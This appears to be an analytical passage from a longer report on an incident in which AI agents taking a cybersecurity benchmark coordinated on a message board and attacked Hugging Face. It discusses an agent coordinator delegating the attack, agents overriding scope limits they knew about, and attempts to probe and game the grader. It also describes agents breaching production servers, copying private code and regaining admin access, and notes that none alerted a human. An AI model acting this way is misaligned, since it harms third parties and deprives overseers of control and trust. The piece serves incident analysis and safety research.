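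PHASEONE[big] reasoned that it should build a way to delegate, "not own everything", and went on to send hundreds of assignments. It sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was nearer 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators became busier. Agents that accepted its assignments often delegated work from them to other agents.

Wijk and colleagues picked 30 runs at random and found that 9 had at some point received work traceable to PHASEONE[big]. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be from 17% to 48%, or roughly 200 to 580 of the 1,200 agents. Agents that received this work didn't necessarily complete it.

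Some of the briefs were fairly good. An early one listed the parts of a problem that PHASEONE[big] was already working on, suggested others for the recipient, and asked it to avoid duplicate work. A later one asked agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and those that ran the test. It stated the goal, said the two were probably separate, and asked for negative results too. The recipients found no link, and PHASEONE[big] seems to have abandoned the attack. Its transcript ends soon afterwards, though, so it may just have run out of budget.

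The best evidence that PHASEONE[big] changed what other agents did comes from one line of experiments on how the grader worked. Several agents had tried such experiments on 9 July, but interest faded. PHASEONE[big] then made them a priority, put a series of agents in charge and told them to recruit volunteers. The attempts on 10 July failed. Early the next day, a recruit with technical help from at least half a dozen other agents obtained a little information about the grader. The objective had passed from PHASEONE[big], as coordinator, to a recruiter and then to a volunteer. The work might well have lapsed without PHASEONE[big].

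PHASEONE[big] contributed several assignments once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, but it did not lead the attack. The founder had suggested looking there, other agents found the ways in, and an agent called JAN183411 became one of the main coordinators.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could crash an agent's run or keep the agent from finishing its task. The agent usually had little to gain, since its run might end before anyone could use the result. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and some pressured them heavily.

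One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged the first to keep its promise, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent eventually reasoned, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice", but Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment. A different volunteer announced a test on 9 July and never reported back. Within minutes, other agents were warning the group not to repeat the test.

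These agents were willing to give up their assigned task for an objective that came from somebody else. But some believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the answer, so they may have thought they had little to lose. Agents could also decline. The one that first proposed the grader experiments prepared to run a version itself, decided the risk to its task outweighed the benefit, and cancelled it minutes before submitting.

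### Why agents joined work they knew was out of scope

About 700 agents joined the attack. On 11 July, participation among agents on the board rose from around 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed an early success. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
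| :- | :- |
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared resources or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software in their test | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because the attack looked useful, and only a quarter cited an assignment or a division of labour. Objectives spread partly through direct briefs, but news of a success was probably more important.

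Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the test's own server. Another wrote that the work was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Unlike the charity's venue subagent, which broke a limit that its orchestrator had failed to pass on, these agents had the test's limits in their own contexts and overrode them. More complete briefs would therefore not have solved the problem.

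Ethical doubts occasionally changed what the agents did. One agent judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but put the idea to the board first. A peer vetoed it as social engineering, meaning manipulation of a person to get around security. The agent that had suggested the email then dropped the plan, even though it was ignoring limits set by its instructions.

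No agent alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some of these reasoned that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it. Others raised their concerns on the message board, as if it were the proper authority.

### What the attack means for the argument about reach

The argument about reach holds only if a harmful goal starts in one context, briefs carry it to subagents, the subagents follow those briefs, and the group can do more than a single instance could. The attack offers some support for each of these conditions, but it is a messy test.

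The goal of passing an ExploitGym task was narrow and mattered only to an agent taking ExploitGym, yet it led hundreds of instances to attack a company that wasn't running the test. To do this, they didn't need to want to seize power or plan for anything beyond the test.

However, the agents already had much the same goal before they met, because OpenAI had given them all the same kind of test. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A coordinator didn't have to persuade these agents that passing was worthwhile. The ideas that spread on the board were mostly about how to pass, such as the belief that the grader would check the agents' methods and the plan to look for clues at Hugging Face. The attack therefore provides little evidence about whether an orchestrator could give a harmful goal to subagents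 that didn't already have it.

Agents sometimes went beyond the shared goal, helping others with different tasks and sharing discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves. OpenAI judged that messages between peers were one factor that caused models "to deviate from their goal". OpenAI's training of models to work together may have contributed to this, though nobody has tested how much.

The goal may also have come partly from training, not only from context. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written before the investigation, treats the attack as a textbook case of an AI pursuing a trained desire to succeed at tasks. On this reading, training supplied a general drive and ExploitGym only determined what counted as success. OpenAI's review found that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident, which partly fits this reading.

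But in preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. The most plausible explanation is that training had given the models a tendency to pursue a passing score, and the setting did little to restrain it.

The attack is harder to compare with ordinary delegation because agents on the board had no formal authority over one another, and anyone could post under any name. Some ignored requests to hold off, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal before going ahead. An official orchestrator has an advantage in getting agents to comply, because its software delivers a brief as an instruction. But its subagents often have fewer tools, and many never see what their peers are doing. It's unclear whether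 a harmful objective would spread more or less easily under an official orchestrator.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a single agent probably couldn't have reached several of the group's milestones, partly because some experiments needed one agent to finish its run while others watched for the result. Yet by 13 July, the group still had no general way to pass the impossible tasks. The investigators also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction. The agents did serious damage to Hugging Face, running their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloading four private code repositories.

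### After the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because an outside process ended their runs. By early that morning, all eleven agents that an AI analysis had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were inactive. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply.

This could mean that fewer agents pursued the goal because its coordinators had stopped. But many ordinary participants stopped at the same time, and the attack had found little useful information about the grader, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right. The remaining agents continued the attack, copying private source code on 13 July, the day Hugging Face cut off their access. Another coordinator was active by then.

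Some of the agents' work was still usable after they stopped running. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents in a separate test run found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage. They used these to regain administrator access to an internal OpenAI service, then reached other parts of the company's infrastructure. These agents ran on a different internal model with different later-stage training, and they didn't need a coordinator to brief them.

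OpenAI treats this as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. It is good evidence that the means to pursue a goal can persist, but weaker evidence that the goal itself did, because the later agents were also taking a cybersecurity test and had their own reason to use what they found. Wijk and colleagues saw signs of similar inheritance on the message board, where later agents adopted a message-signing method that the first group had introduced to prevent impersonation.

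### A failure of alignment or of system design?

Commentators disagree about what kind of failure this was. Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes two extremes. In one account, the agents formed an early machine civilization, with institutions and a primitive culture. In the other, OpenAI suffered an ordinary security failure caused by poor isolation, exposed credentials and excessive privileges.

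Haldar takes a position close to the second view in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, arguing that basic engineering, including better monitoring of network traffic and records that agents couldn't alter, would have made the attack much harder. The software around the models was also deliberately permissive because OpenAI wanted to measure their full abilities. Haldar objects to describing the agents as giddy or self-sacrificing and would prefer an account closer to an air-crash report.

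OpenAI's account gives this view considerable support. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert traced suspicious activity to another ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised board. The staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

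*How on earth did OpenAI train a model* argues that missing safeguards don't explain the agents' behaviour. The post accepts that OpenAI may have had good reason to switch off the safeguards it uses for released products, since doing so shows how the underlying model behaves. But it asks why that model behaved so badly that more than half the agents on the board joined the attack and none told a human. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

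Both sides are largely right, because one explains how the agents were able to attack and the other explains why they were willing to. Proper isolation would have prevented this attack whatever the agents were inclined to do. But isolation helps much less in a hierarchy, where builders deliberately let agents send each other work. Safety there depends more on whether a subagent questions an assignment it recognises as out of scope, and most of these agents went ahead despite such doubts.

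Anderson concludes that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. That may well be true in general, but many of these agents were already trying to cheat before they found the board, and the group made that problem much larger.

### How reliable is the evidence?

Wijk and colleagues had an unusually complete record. In a test of 100 random messages, they could trace 93 to the exact action that had produced them. But many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read them. It made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and may have exaggerated how well they coordinated. The investigators saw no sign that it lied, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

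The figures for PHASEONE[big] need particular caution. The estimate that it sent 10% of assignments compares counts from two different methods of identifying assignments. OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information, although the investigators say they disclosed every redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

The investigators couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it, so they couldn't rerun the events with PHASEONE[big] removed. Researchers could learn more by giving new groups of agents impossible tasks and a harmless shared project, and including a coordinator in only some of the groups. Adding agents with solvable tasks would show whether assignments can recruit agents that don't already have a reason to join.

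ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, but OpenAI counts only 198 tasks, or 22%, that no model has solved. Part of the gap may come from tasks that models passed by an unintended route, which OpenAI's count would leave out.

The other difference concerns motive. OpenAI says the agents went to Hugging Face to find solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted information about the grader. Their AI analysis identified this as the primary motive of about 60% of the agents it examined, compared with roughly 30% for solutions or records of other attempts. Many agents had both motives. If Wijk and colleagues are right, the attack is stronger evidence of a shared objective, because information about the grader could help every agent on the board, whereas an agent looking for its own answer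 is mostly working for itself.
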